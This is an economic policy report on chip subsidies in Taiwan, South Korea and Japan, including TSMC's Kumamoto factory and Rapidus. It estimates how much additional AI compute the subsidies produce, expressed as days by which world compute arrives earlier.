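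Micron is the clearest case of direct support for HBM, which has been scarce. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' A+ programme funded the company's HBM research, President Lai Ching-te said in October 2026 when he opened its new packaging and testing plant in Taichung (Focus Taiwan's *AI demand highlights Taiwan's semiconductor capabilities* (2026)). He did not say how much it received. Taiwanese research grants could cover up to half of a project's cost in 2020, according to Deloitte's *Survey of Global Investment and Innovation Incentives* (2020), so Micron would normally pay at least half.

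The Taichung plant, which Micron finished in just over a year, will package and test HBM. It can increase the supply of finished stacks only if Micron has enough DRAM dies to fill them. Micron has invested more than NT$1.4 trillion in Taiwan over three decades, so a research grant probably did not determine whether the company stayed.

Taiwan also has three investment programmes that offer financing and help with land, water and electricity. The government has extended them to the end of 2027 and opened them to more foreign companies. As in South Korea, the cheap loans are worth little to companies that can already borrow cheaply, but the help with sites and grid connections could be worth more.

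### Land and permits

In 2023 TSMC dropped its plan to build a factory for processes beyond 2 nanometres at Longtan, in northern Taiwan, because residents objected. It turned instead to Tainan and Kaohsiung in the south. *TSMC seeks approval for advanced fab in expanded Hsinchu Science Park* (Chang and Huang, 2026) reports that by May 2026 many of the residents had reportedly changed their minds and the science park's managers were again seeking approval. Private owners hold up to 88% of the land. Press reports put TSMC's possible investment at NT$500–600 billion, though the company has not confirmed that it will build there.

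Taoyuan, the city that includes Longtan, has tried to win residents over with meetings and public works. 楊 (2026) reports in *龍科三期拚9月核定 桃市府助攻台積電等大廠來落腳* that the city held 88 formal meetings on the expansion and promised to build a replacement school before closing the old one. Its plans also include recycled water, an extra-high-voltage substation, better power lines and new roads. The city expected the cabinet to approve the scheme in September 2026. Approval came on 2 December, and the first plots should be available from the end of 2028 (SETN's *台積電有望重返龍潭？* (2026)).

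If construction takes two to three years, a Longtan factory could start production around 2031 and reach full volume a year or two later. The delay since 2023 probably reduced TSMC's output only slightly, because the company had other sites. It had 13 plants under construction across Taiwan in 2026, so a lack of land wasn't stopping it from building then. Land could matter more for the next round of factories, since each large site takes years to prepare.

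### Power and water

Electricity is the more serious limit because it affects every site on the island. S&P Global Ratings estimated in 2024 that TSMC had used about 9% of Taiwan's electricity in 2023 and could need about 24% by 2030. Taiwan uses roughly 280 terawatt-hours a year, so 9% is an average load of about 2.9 gigawatts. If that total stayed the same, 24% would be 7.7 gigawatts. TSMC has since announced much more investment in Taiwan and the United States, so the 2030 share could be higher or lower than forecast.

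Taiwan would have to supply those extra gigawatts with little domestic fuel. It imports nearly all its energy and shut its last operating nuclear reactor in May 2025. AmCham Taiwan's *2026 semiconductor position paper* (2026), from the American business chamber there, puts energy security first among its four priorities for the industry and calls for more varied energy sources.

Critics count cheap power as a hidden subsidy. The economist Wang Ping, quoted by 盧, argues that by providing cheap electricity, water and skilled labour, Taiwanese society as a whole pays part of the chipmakers' bills. TSMC disputes that its electricity is cheap. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, told analysts in October 2024 that the company's power price in Taiwan had doubled in a few years and would soon be the highest of any region where it operates.

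Both claims can be right, because a high price can still be below the cost of supplying the power. Taipower, the state utility, made heavy losses after fuel prices rose in 2022. At TSMC's 2023 consumption, each NT$1 per kilowatt-hour below cost would have saved it about NT$25 billion, nearly half the cost of the Article 10-2 credit for all four companies. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the gap between TSMC's tariff and the cost of supply, so the size of this subsidy is unknown.

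The government is also considering making large electricity users supply some of their own power. In July 2026 legislators debated an energy bill that would require these users to install generators and storage, and one independent member called it preparation for war (SETN's *台積電加碼赴美惹「掏空台灣」疑慮！龔明鑫掛「這1」保證* (2026)). The requirement would work like a tax on TSMC, though it might let a factory open where the grid is too weak to supply it.

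Water has been easier to manage. During the 2021 drought, the government cut supplies to industrial users in several cities by about 15%, and TSMC brought in water by tanker and did not report lost production. Recycled water, like the supply planned for Longtan, makes factories less dependent on rain, but treating it takes more electricity.

The main limit in 2026 was TSMC's shortage of finished cleanrooms. Power is likely to matter most for factories opening around 2030. A government that wanted more AI chips from Taiwan would therefore do better to build power stations and transmission lines than to raise the 5% credit.

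### New factories at home and abroad

TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in volume in late 2025 and plans to start its next full generation, A14 (1.4 nanometres), in 2028. In July 2026 the head of Taiwan's science council said the company would also build three more packaging plants at Chiayi, in the south-west (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026)).

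TSMC's largest announced investment, however, is in the United States. In July 2026 it added $100 billion to its American plans, bringing the total to $265 billion (Chuang, *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home*, 2026). Taiwan's government approved $44 billion of TSMC's American investment between December 2020 and September 2026, about 17% of the planned total (Focus Taiwan, *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020*, 2026). Approval permits TSMC to invest but does not show that it has spent the money.

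| Location | Plan | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, several cities | 13 plants | Under construction |
| Chiayi, Taiwan | Three more packaging plants | Announced |
| Longtan, Taiwan | Possible factory beyond 2 nanometres | Land available from the end of 2028 |
| Arizona | $265 billion in total | $44 billion approved by Taiwan |
| Texas | Possible factories, including a role in Terafab | Under discussion |

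The Texas talks are the least certain. C.C. Wei told analysts in October that TSMC would have to run any Terafab factory it joined. Elon Musk had appeared to rule that out a week earlier. Morningstar analysts estimated that matching Terafab's full planned size would triple TSMC's effective capacity, but they left the project out of their forecasts because there was no agreement yet (Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*).

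American tariff policy encourages chipmakers to build in the United States. Those that do can import chips tariff-free, up to 2.5 times the capacity they add there, Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin told the legislature on 4 December 2026. Taiwan is also offering a first $800 million of state-backed financing to firms that invest in America (UDN's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅*). TSMC's smaller suppliers might need such loans, though TSMC itself hardly does.

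As with Kumamoto, factories abroad raise world output only if TSMC would have had to wait longer to use the same machines in Taiwan. Such delays should become more common as Taiwan's power supply tightens. Foreign factories would also partly protect supply if Taiwan's output were interrupted.

### Keeping the newest processes in Taiwan

Taiwan's government said in July 2026 that it would work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology on the island (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026)). In late 2025, officials described the working rule as "N-2", under which factories abroad should stay two generations behind the newest process in Taiwan.

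The government can enforce this because large investments abroad need its approval. EY's tax bulletin *安永稅務剖析* (2025) reports that the legislature tightened the approval system in 2025 to stop key technology from leaving Taiwan, and let the cabinet decide when the new rules would start. Fines for investing without approval, or for ignoring its conditions, reach NT$10 million (about $310,000) per violation. Such a fine would be negligible for TSMC, but the government can also order a company to withdraw the investment.

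How the rule applies depends on how officials count generations. When 3-nanometre production starts in Kumamoto in December 2028, it will be two generations behind A14. But TSMC's second Arizona factory should start 3-nanometre production in 2027, when the company's 2-nanometre lines in Taiwan will be about two years old. That is a gap of one generation, or two if officials count the 1.6-nanometre process planned for late 2026 as a separate generation.

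The rule hardly affects AI chips for now, because the main accelerators use 3-nanometre processes, which TSMC is allowed to use abroad. If accelerators moved to 2 nanometres before the government allowed that process abroad, TSMC would have to make them in Taiwan, where power is likely to be scarcest. The rule, which is meant to protect Taiwan's lead, could then reduce the supply of AI chips.

### Would TSMC have invested anyway?

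In 2023 the Ministry of Economic Affairs defended the credit by arguing that the United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Union were offering large incentives, and that Taiwan had to keep pace to protect its key industries (TIPLO's *Taiwan Legislature adopts amendment to Statute for Industrial Innovation by three readings* (2023)). The rules fit this argument about where companies build, because only research and machines in Taiwan earn the credit.

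Taiwan's 5% credit can't match America's 35%. TSMC keeps building in Taiwan because its engineers and suppliers are there and construction costs less. A tax adviser quoted by 盧 says that American and European governments have to pay to attract chipmakers because they lack the full supply chain that Taiwan already has. The adviser would rather help the smaller suppliers that lose orders if they can't afford to follow TSMC abroad.

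Chen Kuo-liang, a public finance professor at National Chengchi University, argues that tax breaks shouldn't be a bonus for a company that is already a global giant. An unnamed industry consultant told 盧 that TSMC would invest to protect its competitive position even without the tax breaks. TSMC declined to comment. Critics also point out that American grants came with conditions, including limits on share buybacks and a requirement to return part of any excess profit, while Taiwan attaches no similar conditions.

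The timing of TSMC's investment supports the critics. The credit began in January 2023, but the company's capital spending was lower in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. It rose later, when orders for AI chips rose, though the credit's rate hadn't changed. Spending might have fallen further without the credit, but an effect worth at most a few per cent of investment would be hard to detect amid such large swings in demand. The credit cost twice as much as forecast, which 盧 blames on the AI investment boom. If the NT$53 billion is for 2023, though, the boom can't explain much of the overrun, and the forecast was probably too low from the start.

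The research credit is easier to defend because knowledge gained in one company's research can help its suppliers and rivals, so a company may do less research than would be best for the industry. The credit is also larger, at 25% compared with 5% for equipment. Any extra research would affect output mainly in the 2030s, through new processes and better packaging. Critics reply that TSMC needs each new process to keep its customers and would develop it anyway.

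Another objection, made in an editorial in Taiwan's Economic Daily News, is that the global minimum tax undermines credits like Taiwan's, which the state does not pay out in cash. Large multinationals now have to pay at least 15% in tax, and if a credit takes them below that, a government can collect the difference. Article 10-2 mostly avoids this problem because it already requires a 15% tax rate, but that requirement also limits how generous the credit can be. Raising the equipment rate from 5% to 20% would do little for a company already paying close to 15%.

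The editorial recommends evaluating existing credits before adding new ones, and the Finance Ministry has also advised waiting to see the results of recent changes. The legislature's August 2026 amendments to the statute focused on start-ups and employees' shares. From January 2027, employees will be able to defer tax on up to NT$10 million of company stock, twice the previous limit (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan boosts talent retention with innovation law changes*). This may help chipmakers keep the experienced engineers they need to raise yields in new factories in Arizona and Taiwan.

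## Studies of whether chip subsidies add output

Critics of Taiwan's tax credit say that TSMC would have built the same factories without it. Economists test claims like this by estimating what would have happened without the subsidy, either by comparing firms that received different amounts of support or by modeling the industry with the policy removed. Few economists have done this for chips, and their data mostly end before the AI boom. Their results suggest that subsidies have a fairly clear effect on where chipmakers build and which of them grow, but a much weaker effect on how much the world produces.

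### Four effects of the same subsidy

Suppose that a government gives a company $2 billion towards a factory that will make 10,000 wafers a month. The factory opens in January 2029, runs for ten years and makes 1.2 million wafers in total. The amount that the subsidy adds to world output depends on what the company would otherwise have done:

| Effect of the subsidy | Without the subsidy | Extra wafers by the end of 2030 | Extra wafers, 2029–38 |
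|---|---|---|---|
| New output | Nobody builds the factory | 240,000 (100%) | 1,200,000 (100%) |
| Earlier output | The factory opens in January 2030 | 120,000 (50%) | 120,000 (10%) |
| Moved output | The same factory opens in another country in January 2029 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher profit | The same factory opens in the same place in January 2029 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are the additionality, which is

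(world output with the subsidy − world output without it) ÷ output of the subsidised factory

The host country gains all 1.2 million wafers whether the output is new or moved from elsewhere, so national production figures can't show which happened. The size of the effect also depends on the period measured. Opening a factory a year early adds little to its lifetime output, but the extra year accounts for half of what the factory makes by the end of 2030, and chips that arrive before 2030 could matter more for an AI takeoff.

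Competitors may also cancel capacity of their own because they expect the new factory to lower prices. If a completely new factory makes 10,000 wafers a month and a rival cancels 4,000, the factory's additionality falls from 100% to 60%.

### Subsidised firms gain market share

The broadest statistical evidence comes from the MAGIC database of subsidies to large manufacturers. The OECD's *The market implications of industrial subsidies* (2025) uses an early version with 482 firms in 14 industries, covering 2005 to 2022. It tests whether firms that received more support did better afterwards, and tries to allow for the possibility that governments chose firms because they were already growing or failing.

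Raising a firm's subsidies by one percentage point of its revenue increased its market share by up to about as much as that share changed in a typical year. Subsidized firms spent somewhat more on investment in money terms, but their investment didn't rise relative to the capital they already had. Productivity growth stayed the same or fell. Profits did not rise in the year of the subsidy, which suggests that firms weren't simply keeping the money. The OECD thinks they may have used it to cut prices or to discourage competitors from investing.

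If subsidies created a lot of new capacity, the investment rate should have risen. This result calls for caution for three reasons. It is an average that includes makers of steel, ships and cement. Chip factories take years to build, and the OECD warns that some effects may appear late. Tax concessions, the main form of support for chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan, had generally positive effects on firms.

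Other research in the OECD's review has similar findings. State aid to listed European companies between 2016 and 2023 raised their employment and revenue but not their investment. British regional grants did increase local investment and employment, particularly at small establishments. Subsidies are more likely to have that kind of effect on a small supplier that struggles to borrow than on TSMC.

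In 2026 the OECD calculated how much of the change in firms' market shares could be due to subsidies. For each firm, it multiplied the estimated effect of a subsidy by the amount the firm received relative to its industry's average, then divided the result by the firm's actual change in market share. Subsidies explained about 22% of the gains of firms that grew between 2005 and 2023, and 59% of the gains of Chinese firms.

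The 22% is based on market shares, so it doesn't show whether subsidies added to total chip output. One firm can gain share only if others lose it. If subsidies doubled the world's chip output and every firm kept its share, this method would show no effect.

Subsidies can raise world capacity, as they did for solar panels. Solar manufacturing is the most heavily subsidised industry in the database relative to revenue, and the OECD says that support led firms to build far more capacity than the market needed. Prices fell, and by 2024 producers were losing money and cutting jobs. But solar panels from different makers are close substitutes, unlike leading-edge chips, and the supply of EUV machines and chip yields would limit output before subsidies could cause a similar glut in chips.

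Support for chipmakers averaged just over 2% of their revenue between 2005 and 2024, according to the OECD, and reached nearly 10% for Chinese firms in 2021 and 2022. The OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* reports that support has risen considerably relative to revenue since at least 2020. Support rose again in 2024, but the ratio fell slightly because sales grew by 30%. For a company that invests a third of its revenue, as TSMC planned to do in 2026, support worth 2% of revenue would cover 6% of investment. The OECD's database does not yet include equity that governments provide on below-market terms, so it omits part of the support for companies like Rapidus.

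### Japanese memory chips in the 1980s

Chipmakers get better at a process by using it, which economists call learning by doing. As yields rise and costs fall, a company can sell more chips at a lower price and gain more experience. This could make a subsidy more effective, because the extra wafers made this year would also reduce the cost of next year's.

Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman used this idea to study how Japan entered the memory market. In *Market Access and International Competition* (1988), they modeled the competition between American and Japanese makers of 16-kilobit memory chips from 1978 to 1983 and fitted the model to what had happened. When they removed Japan's import barriers from the model, the Japanese firms were uncompetitive both at home and abroad. They also found that the protection left Japan worse off overall.

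The Japanese firms' output therefore added to Japan's total, but it partly replaced American output. If several firms share a market, each has less experience and higher costs than one firm would have alone, so a new entrant can slow the fall in world prices. The study examines trade barriers in a market where buyers could get as many chips as they wanted at the going price, which buyers of AI chips in 2026 could not.

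Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured learning by doing directly in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), using quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on makers of seven generations of DRAM. According to a summary by Goldberg and colleagues, costs fell by 20–30% each time experience doubled. A firm learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one a competitor made, and it learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones. Little of this experience carried over to the next generation of chips.

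A subsidy for a memory line could therefore help rival memory makers abroad, and the effect would largely disappear when the industry moved to a new product. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron change HBM generations every few years. Irwin and Klenow's data don't cover HBM stacking, and they come from an industry with many more competitors than today's three.

### Learning at the foundries

Goldberg and colleagues estimate learning for logic chips. They use 17,089 responses to a quarterly survey in which chip designers reported the price, quantity and features of the wafers they bought from foundries between 2004 and 2019. The sample covers about a fifth of the wafers made for such companies. In simplified form, their cost equation is

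cost of a wafer ∝ experience^(−0.36)

experience = own output on the process + 0.18 × own output on other processes + 0.14 × other countries' output on the process

Doubling experience cuts the cost by about 22% (2^(−0.36) ≈ 0.78). A foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one made abroad, but foreign output is usually so large that it probably contributes more to the foundry's learning in total.

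The estimated rate is 4.5% if the model assumes that foundries learn only from their own work on each process, 12% if they also learn from their other processes, and 22% if they learn from foreign foundries as well. The main evidence for cross-border learning is that latecomers such as China's foundries entered at lower prices than Taiwan's and Japan's and then cut prices more slowly. That pattern fits learning from the leaders, but in China's case early government subsidies could have produced something similar.

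*International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, October 2025) estimated a rate of 44%, with a 95% range of 21–60%, using an earlier version of the same model. The current range is 16–28%. The two ranges overlap, but the estimate halved in four months, so it is a weak basis for calculating the effect of any one factory.

Even the 22% rate implies only a small bonus from Kumamoto. At its late 2025 pace of production, TSMC will have made at least 5 million 3-nanometre wafers by the time its second factory there opens. The first phase adds 72,000 a year, or 1.4% of that total, which would reduce TSMC's costs by about 0.5%. A newcomer would gain more. If it had made no wafers itself but could learn from the same 5 million, it would start with experience equivalent to 700,000 wafers, and making 72,000 in its first year would cut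 its costs by about 3.5%.

A chipmaker that knows it will benefit from experience has a reason to produce more even without a subsidy. Goldberg and colleagues calculate that foundries do this, most of all in Taiwan, where prices would have been about 9% higher if companies had ignored the value of learning. TSMC has in effect given up some profit in order to learn. A subsidy therefore corrects a market failure only for the part of the learning that helps other companies, many of them abroad.

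TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were full in 2026, so a 0.5% saving would not have produced another wafer. Better yields would have produced more chips, but wafer prices reflect yields imperfectly. Foundries often have to replace only wafers that yield less than a contractual minimum, such as 65% in one TSMC contract, and buyers bear the risk above it.

### When every government subsidises

Subsidies in several countries at once could cancel out or reinforce one another. Goldberg and colleagues think a subsidy race might raise world output if the first few units of experience cut costs the most, because having more producers would then be worthwhile. It could also waste money by moving production to less efficient firms. They have not yet simulated which effect is larger.

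A simulation of manufacturing as a whole gives some support to the optimistic view. *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy* (2024) compares a world in which only China and the United States subsidise with one in which every government does. The figures are changes in welfare, a measure of how well off people are:

| | Only China and the US subsidise | Everyone subsidises |
|---|---|---|
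| China | +3.3% | +2.4% |
| United States | +1.3% | +1.3% |
| Japan | −0.6% | +1.1% |
| Rest of the world | −0.4% | +1.5% |

The table does not list South Korea or Taiwan separately. Japan's gain falls to 0.3% if each government has to give all its manufacturing industries the same subsidy rate, so most of the gain comes from choosing between industries. These are welfare gains under each government's best possible policies, and a real chip programme may be far from that. The simulation doesn't estimate chip output, and it leaves out the wait for EUV machines and cleanrooms.

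### The extra cost of building in Japan

To attract a factory, a country has to make up for any extra cost of building there. A subsidy that does only that gives the company a reason to move the factory there, but not to build a second one.

Goldberg and colleagues found that from 2004 to 2019 a wafer cost about 7% less to make in Japan or South Korea than in Taiwan, after allowing for wages, the type of wafer and shared input prices. They interpret the remaining difference as subsidies, although it could include other national advantages missing from their data. In the October 2025 version of the paper, the gaps were 8% for Japan and 9% for South Korea.

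The 7% refers to the cost of running a factory, mostly on older processes, and leaves out construction, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that building is much more expensive in Kumamoto than in Tainan. Japan had no leading-edge foundry in those years.

The Kumamoto figures allow a rough test of whether Japan is paying for relocation. If, as seems plausible, $15.7 billion is the cost of a factory for 15,000 wafers a month, each wafer of monthly capacity costs about $1.05 million, around $0.5 million more than the $0.5–0.6 million it costs in Tainan. On these numbers, a 38% subsidy would be worth $0.4 million, or about four-fifths of the difference. TSMC might accept the remaining cost to spread its factories and stay close to Japanese customers, but it would have little reason to increase its worldwide capacity.

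### State support against company investment

No study mentioned here isolates the effect of the Korean or Taiwanese credit, or of the Kumamoto grants. The size of the support relative to the companies' investment at least indicates how large the effect could be.

| Country and company | State support (billion dollars a year) | Company investment (billion dollars a year) | Support as a share of investment |
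|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: TSMC | 1.7–5.4 | 56 | 3–10% |
| South Korea: Samsung and SK Hynix | 10.7–18.8 | 75 | 14–25% |
| Japan: TSMC's second Kumamoto factory | 0.7–0.8 | 2.2 | 34–38% |

Taiwan's low figure is the whole tax credit that four companies received in one year, probably 2023. The high figure assumes that TSMC spends $10.2 billion on research in 2026 and that its entire $56 billion of investment, including machines installed abroad, qualifies for the 5% credit. Only $2.8 billion of it would reduce the cost of factories, and the rest would be for research. The Korean row uses the 100 trillion won a year assumed earlier. The Japanese row spreads the first phase over the five years to 2028, and the investment in that row is part of TSMC's worldwide total.

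Together the three governments give these companies support equivalent to $13–25 billion a year, or 10–19% of the $131 billion they invest.

A simple rule converts a subsidy into extra investment. Suppose that investment rises by ε per cent when the cost of a factory falls by 1%. If the state pays a share s of the cost, then the part of the investment that would not have happened without it is

1 − (1 − s)^ε

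Economists often start by assuming ε = 1, which makes the additional part equal to the state's share of the cost. That would be 5% for Taiwan's equipment credit and 14–25% for South Korea. With ε = 0.5, it would be 2.5% and 7–13%. During a cleanroom shortage, ε could be close to zero for two or three years, because a company can't build faster even if building is cheaper. The OECD's finding that the investment rate did not respond also suggests a low ε.

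### An incumbent building at home

An additionality of 0–20% seems reasonable for an established company building in its home country. TSMC is near the bottom of that range because its credit is small and it was already pressing suppliers to deliver earlier. The Korean memory makers might be around 10%, since their credit is three or four times as large as TSMC's relative to investment.

The formula gives up to 25% for South Korea, but reaching that figure would require the companies to find machines and engineers that nobody else would have used.

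The range would be higher in a slump like the one in 2023, when chipmakers were cutting investment. The OECD finds that cheap loans to industry have tended to increase in crises, when companies need them more.

### A relocated factory

The effect of the Kumamoto subsidy depends on what TSMC would have done with the same machines without it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that TSMC would have installed them elsewhere at the same time, a 30% chance that it would have needed another year to find space, and a 10% chance that it would never have added the capacity. A one-year delay would lose 10% of the output over ten years, so the expected share of output added by the subsidy is 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 100%, or 13%. Over the period to the end of 2030, the same delay would lose 50% of the output, so the expected share is 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 100%, or 25%.

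These chances are guesses. If the chance of delay is 50% and the chance of lost capacity is 25%, the results rise to 30% and 50%, which is probably as high as the evidence allows. The additionality is zero if TSMC had room in Tainan or Arizona all along, which is quite possible because it has 13 plants under construction in Taiwan.

### A new entrant

Rapidus would not have a factory without state money, so everything it makes adds to Japan's chip output. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that government support was vital to the early chip industries of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Through the 1980s the South Korean government paid for most of the country's chip research.

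They also found no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. China had subsidised chipmaking for decades with similar tools without reaching the frontier, which they attribute partly to its poor access to foreign technology. Rapidus has help from IBM and imec, so it meets a condition that many failed programmes didn't. But newcomers in the 1980s were only a few years behind their rivals, and a factory then cost a small fraction of what it costs now.

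The worldwide additionality is lower, because Rapidus needs EUV machines that others want. If d is the share of its machines that other chipmakers would otherwise have used, and q is the number of good chips it gets from each machine compared with those companies, then

additionality = 1 − d ÷ q

Suppose Rapidus buys ten machines, and ASML builds four of them only because Rapidus ordered them. The other six would have gone to TSMC or a memory maker, so d, the share diverted from other companies, is 0.6. If Rapidus gets half as many good chips from each machine as its rivals would, its additionality is −20%, so world output falls while Rapidus learns. If it eventually matches its rivals, its additionality rises to 40%. It would reach 100% only if machines were no longer scarce, or if Rapidus used machines that would otherwise have sat idle because other companies lacked cleanrooms for them.

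For the years before 2030, zero is a reasonable central estimate for Rapidus, with a range of about −100% to +40%. For the 2030s, the range is roughly 0–100% of its output, which may be very small.

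## How much AI compute the subsidised factories add

Japan's subsidy for TSMC's second Kumamoto factory will probably put the world's AI compute two or three days ahead of where it would otherwise be at the end of 2030. A year without chips from Taiwan would set it back by about nine months. These figures, and the other totals and time shifts below, are this report's own calculations, based on the sources named and the assumptions stated.

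### Kumamoto's share of the world's wafers

The first phase at Kumamoto will make 6,000 wafers a month, or 72,000 a year. That is about 2% of the 3.2–3.5 million leading-edge wafers that Epoch AI estimates the world made in 2025. But AI chips used only about 12% of those wafers, so the first phase's annual output would equal 17–19% of the wafers used for AI chips that year.

Neither figure suits a factory that starts production in December 2028. The 2% is Kumamoto's share of a total that is mostly chips for phones and computers. The 19% is calculated as if AI will need no more wafers in 2029 than it did in 2025.

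AI chips used about 400,000 wafers in 2025. Dean expected chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year until 2027 and 1.25-fold a year after that. If AI wafer use grows at those rates, it will reach 1.7 million in 2029, and Kumamoto's 72,000 wafers would be 4.2% of that. If growth stays at 1.65-fold throughout, AI will use 3 million wafers in 2029 and Kumamoto's share will be 2.4%. Dean also expected total leading-edge capacity to expand by about 15% a year. At that rate it would be 5.9 million wafers in 2029, and Kumamoto would make 1.2% of them.

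The 4.2% is probably near the top of the range. At its late-2025 pace, TSMC makes about 1.6 million 3-nanometre wafers a year, and Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86% of that output in 2027. That is nearly 1.4 million wafers, compared with 1.1 million on Dean's rates, although the higher figure includes the processors and networking chips that work alongside accelerators.

### From wafers to H100-equivalents

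The number of dies on a round wafer is approximately

dies per wafer = πr² ÷ A − 2πr ÷ √(2A)

where A is the area of a die and r is the usable radius of the wafer. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the dies that the curved edge cuts off. Dean gives the H100's processing performance as about 15,800 and its performance per square millimetre as 19.4, which makes the die about 814 square millimetres. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 millimetres of a wafer are unusable, so r is 147. The formula then gives 83 − 23, or 60 dies.

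Nvidia's Rubin is a 3-nanometre accelerator, so it is a reasonable example of what Kumamoto could make. Dean projected that Rubin would use 2.4 times as much silicon as an H100 and perform six times as many operations.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 6,000 × 12 | 72,000 |
| Usable H100-sized dies per wafer | 60 × 70% die yield × 95% packaging yield | 40 |
| Rubin accelerators per wafer | 40 ÷ 2.4 | 16.6 |
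| Accelerators a year | 72,000 × 16.6 | 1.2 million |
| H100-equivalents a year | 1.2 million × 6 | 7.2 million |

Each wafer therefore supplies about 100 H100-equivalents. The figure for Google's TPU v7 is similar, at about 80 per wafer. Chiam and colleagues calculate that the same wafers make about twice as many TPU v7s as Rubins, and each TPU counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Across Epoch AI's range of die yields, 50–85%, Kumamoto's annual output would be 5.1–8.7 million H100-equivalents.

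These figures assume that every wafer becomes an accelerator, and they measure only peak operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and the links between chips. A Rubin chip made in 2029 might therefore be further behind the newest chips than its peak speed suggests.

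The world's total in 2029 is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's figures imply that companies sold about 13.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025, when the stock tripled to 20 million. The table projects sales on two paths. On the faster path, sales grow 2.5-fold every year, as they have since 2024. On the slower path, they grow 2.5-fold a year until 2027 and 1.69-fold a year after that, which is the product of Dean's later growth rates for the number of chips (1.25) and their performance (1.35).

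| | Faster path | Slower path |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents sold in 2029 | 520 million | 240 million |
| Kumamoto's share of 2029 sales | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| H100-equivalents sold in 2030 | 1,300 million | 400 million |
| Total stock at the end of 2030 | 2,170 million | 915 million |

The faster path looks too expensive to last. Dean put the full cost of owning an H100-equivalent at $15,000 in 2027. If that cost fell 1.35-fold a year, the chips sold in 2030 would cost about $8 trillion on the faster path and $2.4 trillion on the slower one, compared with the roughly $1 trillion a year that companies were spending on AI in 2026. The slower path also fits the question better, because Kumamoto can add accelerators only if logic is scarce, and Dean expected growth to slow because of scarce logic.

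The starting stock is also uncertain. An annual AI report covered by the Taipei Times in April 2026 put it at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which would raise Kumamoto's share by about a sixth.

### Converting extra chips into time

An extra 3% of chips means little by itself when the total is growing so fast. A more useful measure is how much earlier the world reaches a given amount of compute. If the total is C today and grows by a factor of g a year, then after t years it is C × g^t. A one-off addition of a fraction x raises it to C × (1 + x) at once. Without the addition, the total would have reached that level when g^t = 1 + x, so

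time shift in years = ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(g)

| Growth a year | Shift from an extra 2% | Shift from an extra 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold (the trend since 2022) | 6 days | 29 days |
| 2.5-fold (sales since 2024) | 8 days | 38 days |
| 1.7-fold (after a shortage of logic) | 14 days | 66 days |
| 1.4-fold (if spending stopped rising) | 21 days | 103 days |

The same chips bring the world's supply forward by more days when growth is slow. The gain also shrinks as the world's output grows. If world output grows 2.5-fold a year, a factory that makes 2% of the world's chips in its first year makes 0.8% in its second and 0.3% in its third, so the 8-day gain falls to 3 days and then to about 1.

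### What the Kumamoto subsidy adds by the end of 2030

If Kumamoto runs at its full 6,000 wafers a month from January 2029, it will have made 14.4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. That is 1.6% of the stock on the slower path, which would then be growing about 1.75-fold a year, so the factory's total output would equal about ten days of growth.

With the earlier illustrative estimate of 25% additionality to the end of 2030, the subsidy adds 3.6 million H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of the stock, and the shift is 2.6 days. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

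| Assumption changed | Time shift |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 days |
| Additionality of 0–50% | 0–5.1 days |
| Capacity of 15,000 wafers a month from January 2030 | 4.5 days |
| Die yield of 50–85% | 1.8–3.1 days |
| Half the wafers go to phones and other products | 1.3 days |
| Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 0.7 days |
| Logic is not the scarce input | 0 days |

The result depends most on additionality, and nobody outside TSMC knows its true value. The minimum rule matters nearly as much, because the gain disappears if HBM or packaging limits output in 2029 and 2030. The 1.2 million accelerators a year would need about 7,000 packaging wafers a month, roughly 7% of the 90,000–110,000 a month that Epoch AI expects TSMC to be able to process by the end of 2026.

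The shift would be only about 11 days even if the full 15,000 wafers a month were in place by 2030, with a yield of 85% and additionality of 50%.

The 2.6-day figure is also slightly too high because a new factory takes a year or two to reach full output. If Kumamoto averaged half its capacity in 2029, it would have made a quarter fewer wafers by the end of 2030 than at full capacity.

The subsidy could still be good value even though the time shift is small. Over ten years, at 13% additionality, it would add about 9.4 million H100-equivalents for about $4.1 billion, or $440 each. TSMC's customers pay about $200 for the wafer area in one H100-equivalent, so Japan would pay more than twice the market price of that area for each extra unit. But the finished accelerators would sell for far more than $440 per H100-equivalent.

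### Rapidus at its planned volume

Rapidus plans to start with 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 roughly a year later. Its 2-nanometre wafers should each provide more computing power than TSMC's 3-nanometre ones. If they provide 1.35 times as much, which is one year of improvement on Dean's trend, and Rapidus matches TSMC's yield, each wafer would supply 135 H100-equivalents.

Yield matters much more for Rapidus than for TSMC. In the earlier example of a large die split into four chiplets, 37% of the silicon would work. A wafer would then supply about 71 H100-equivalents, and 25,000 wafers a month would supply 21 million a year. If customers used undivided dies, only about 2% would work and the same factory would supply about 1 million a year.

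On the slower path, the 21 million would be about 3% of world sales in 2031, but only if every wafer went to AI chips. Rapidus now plans to make chips for cars and robots first.

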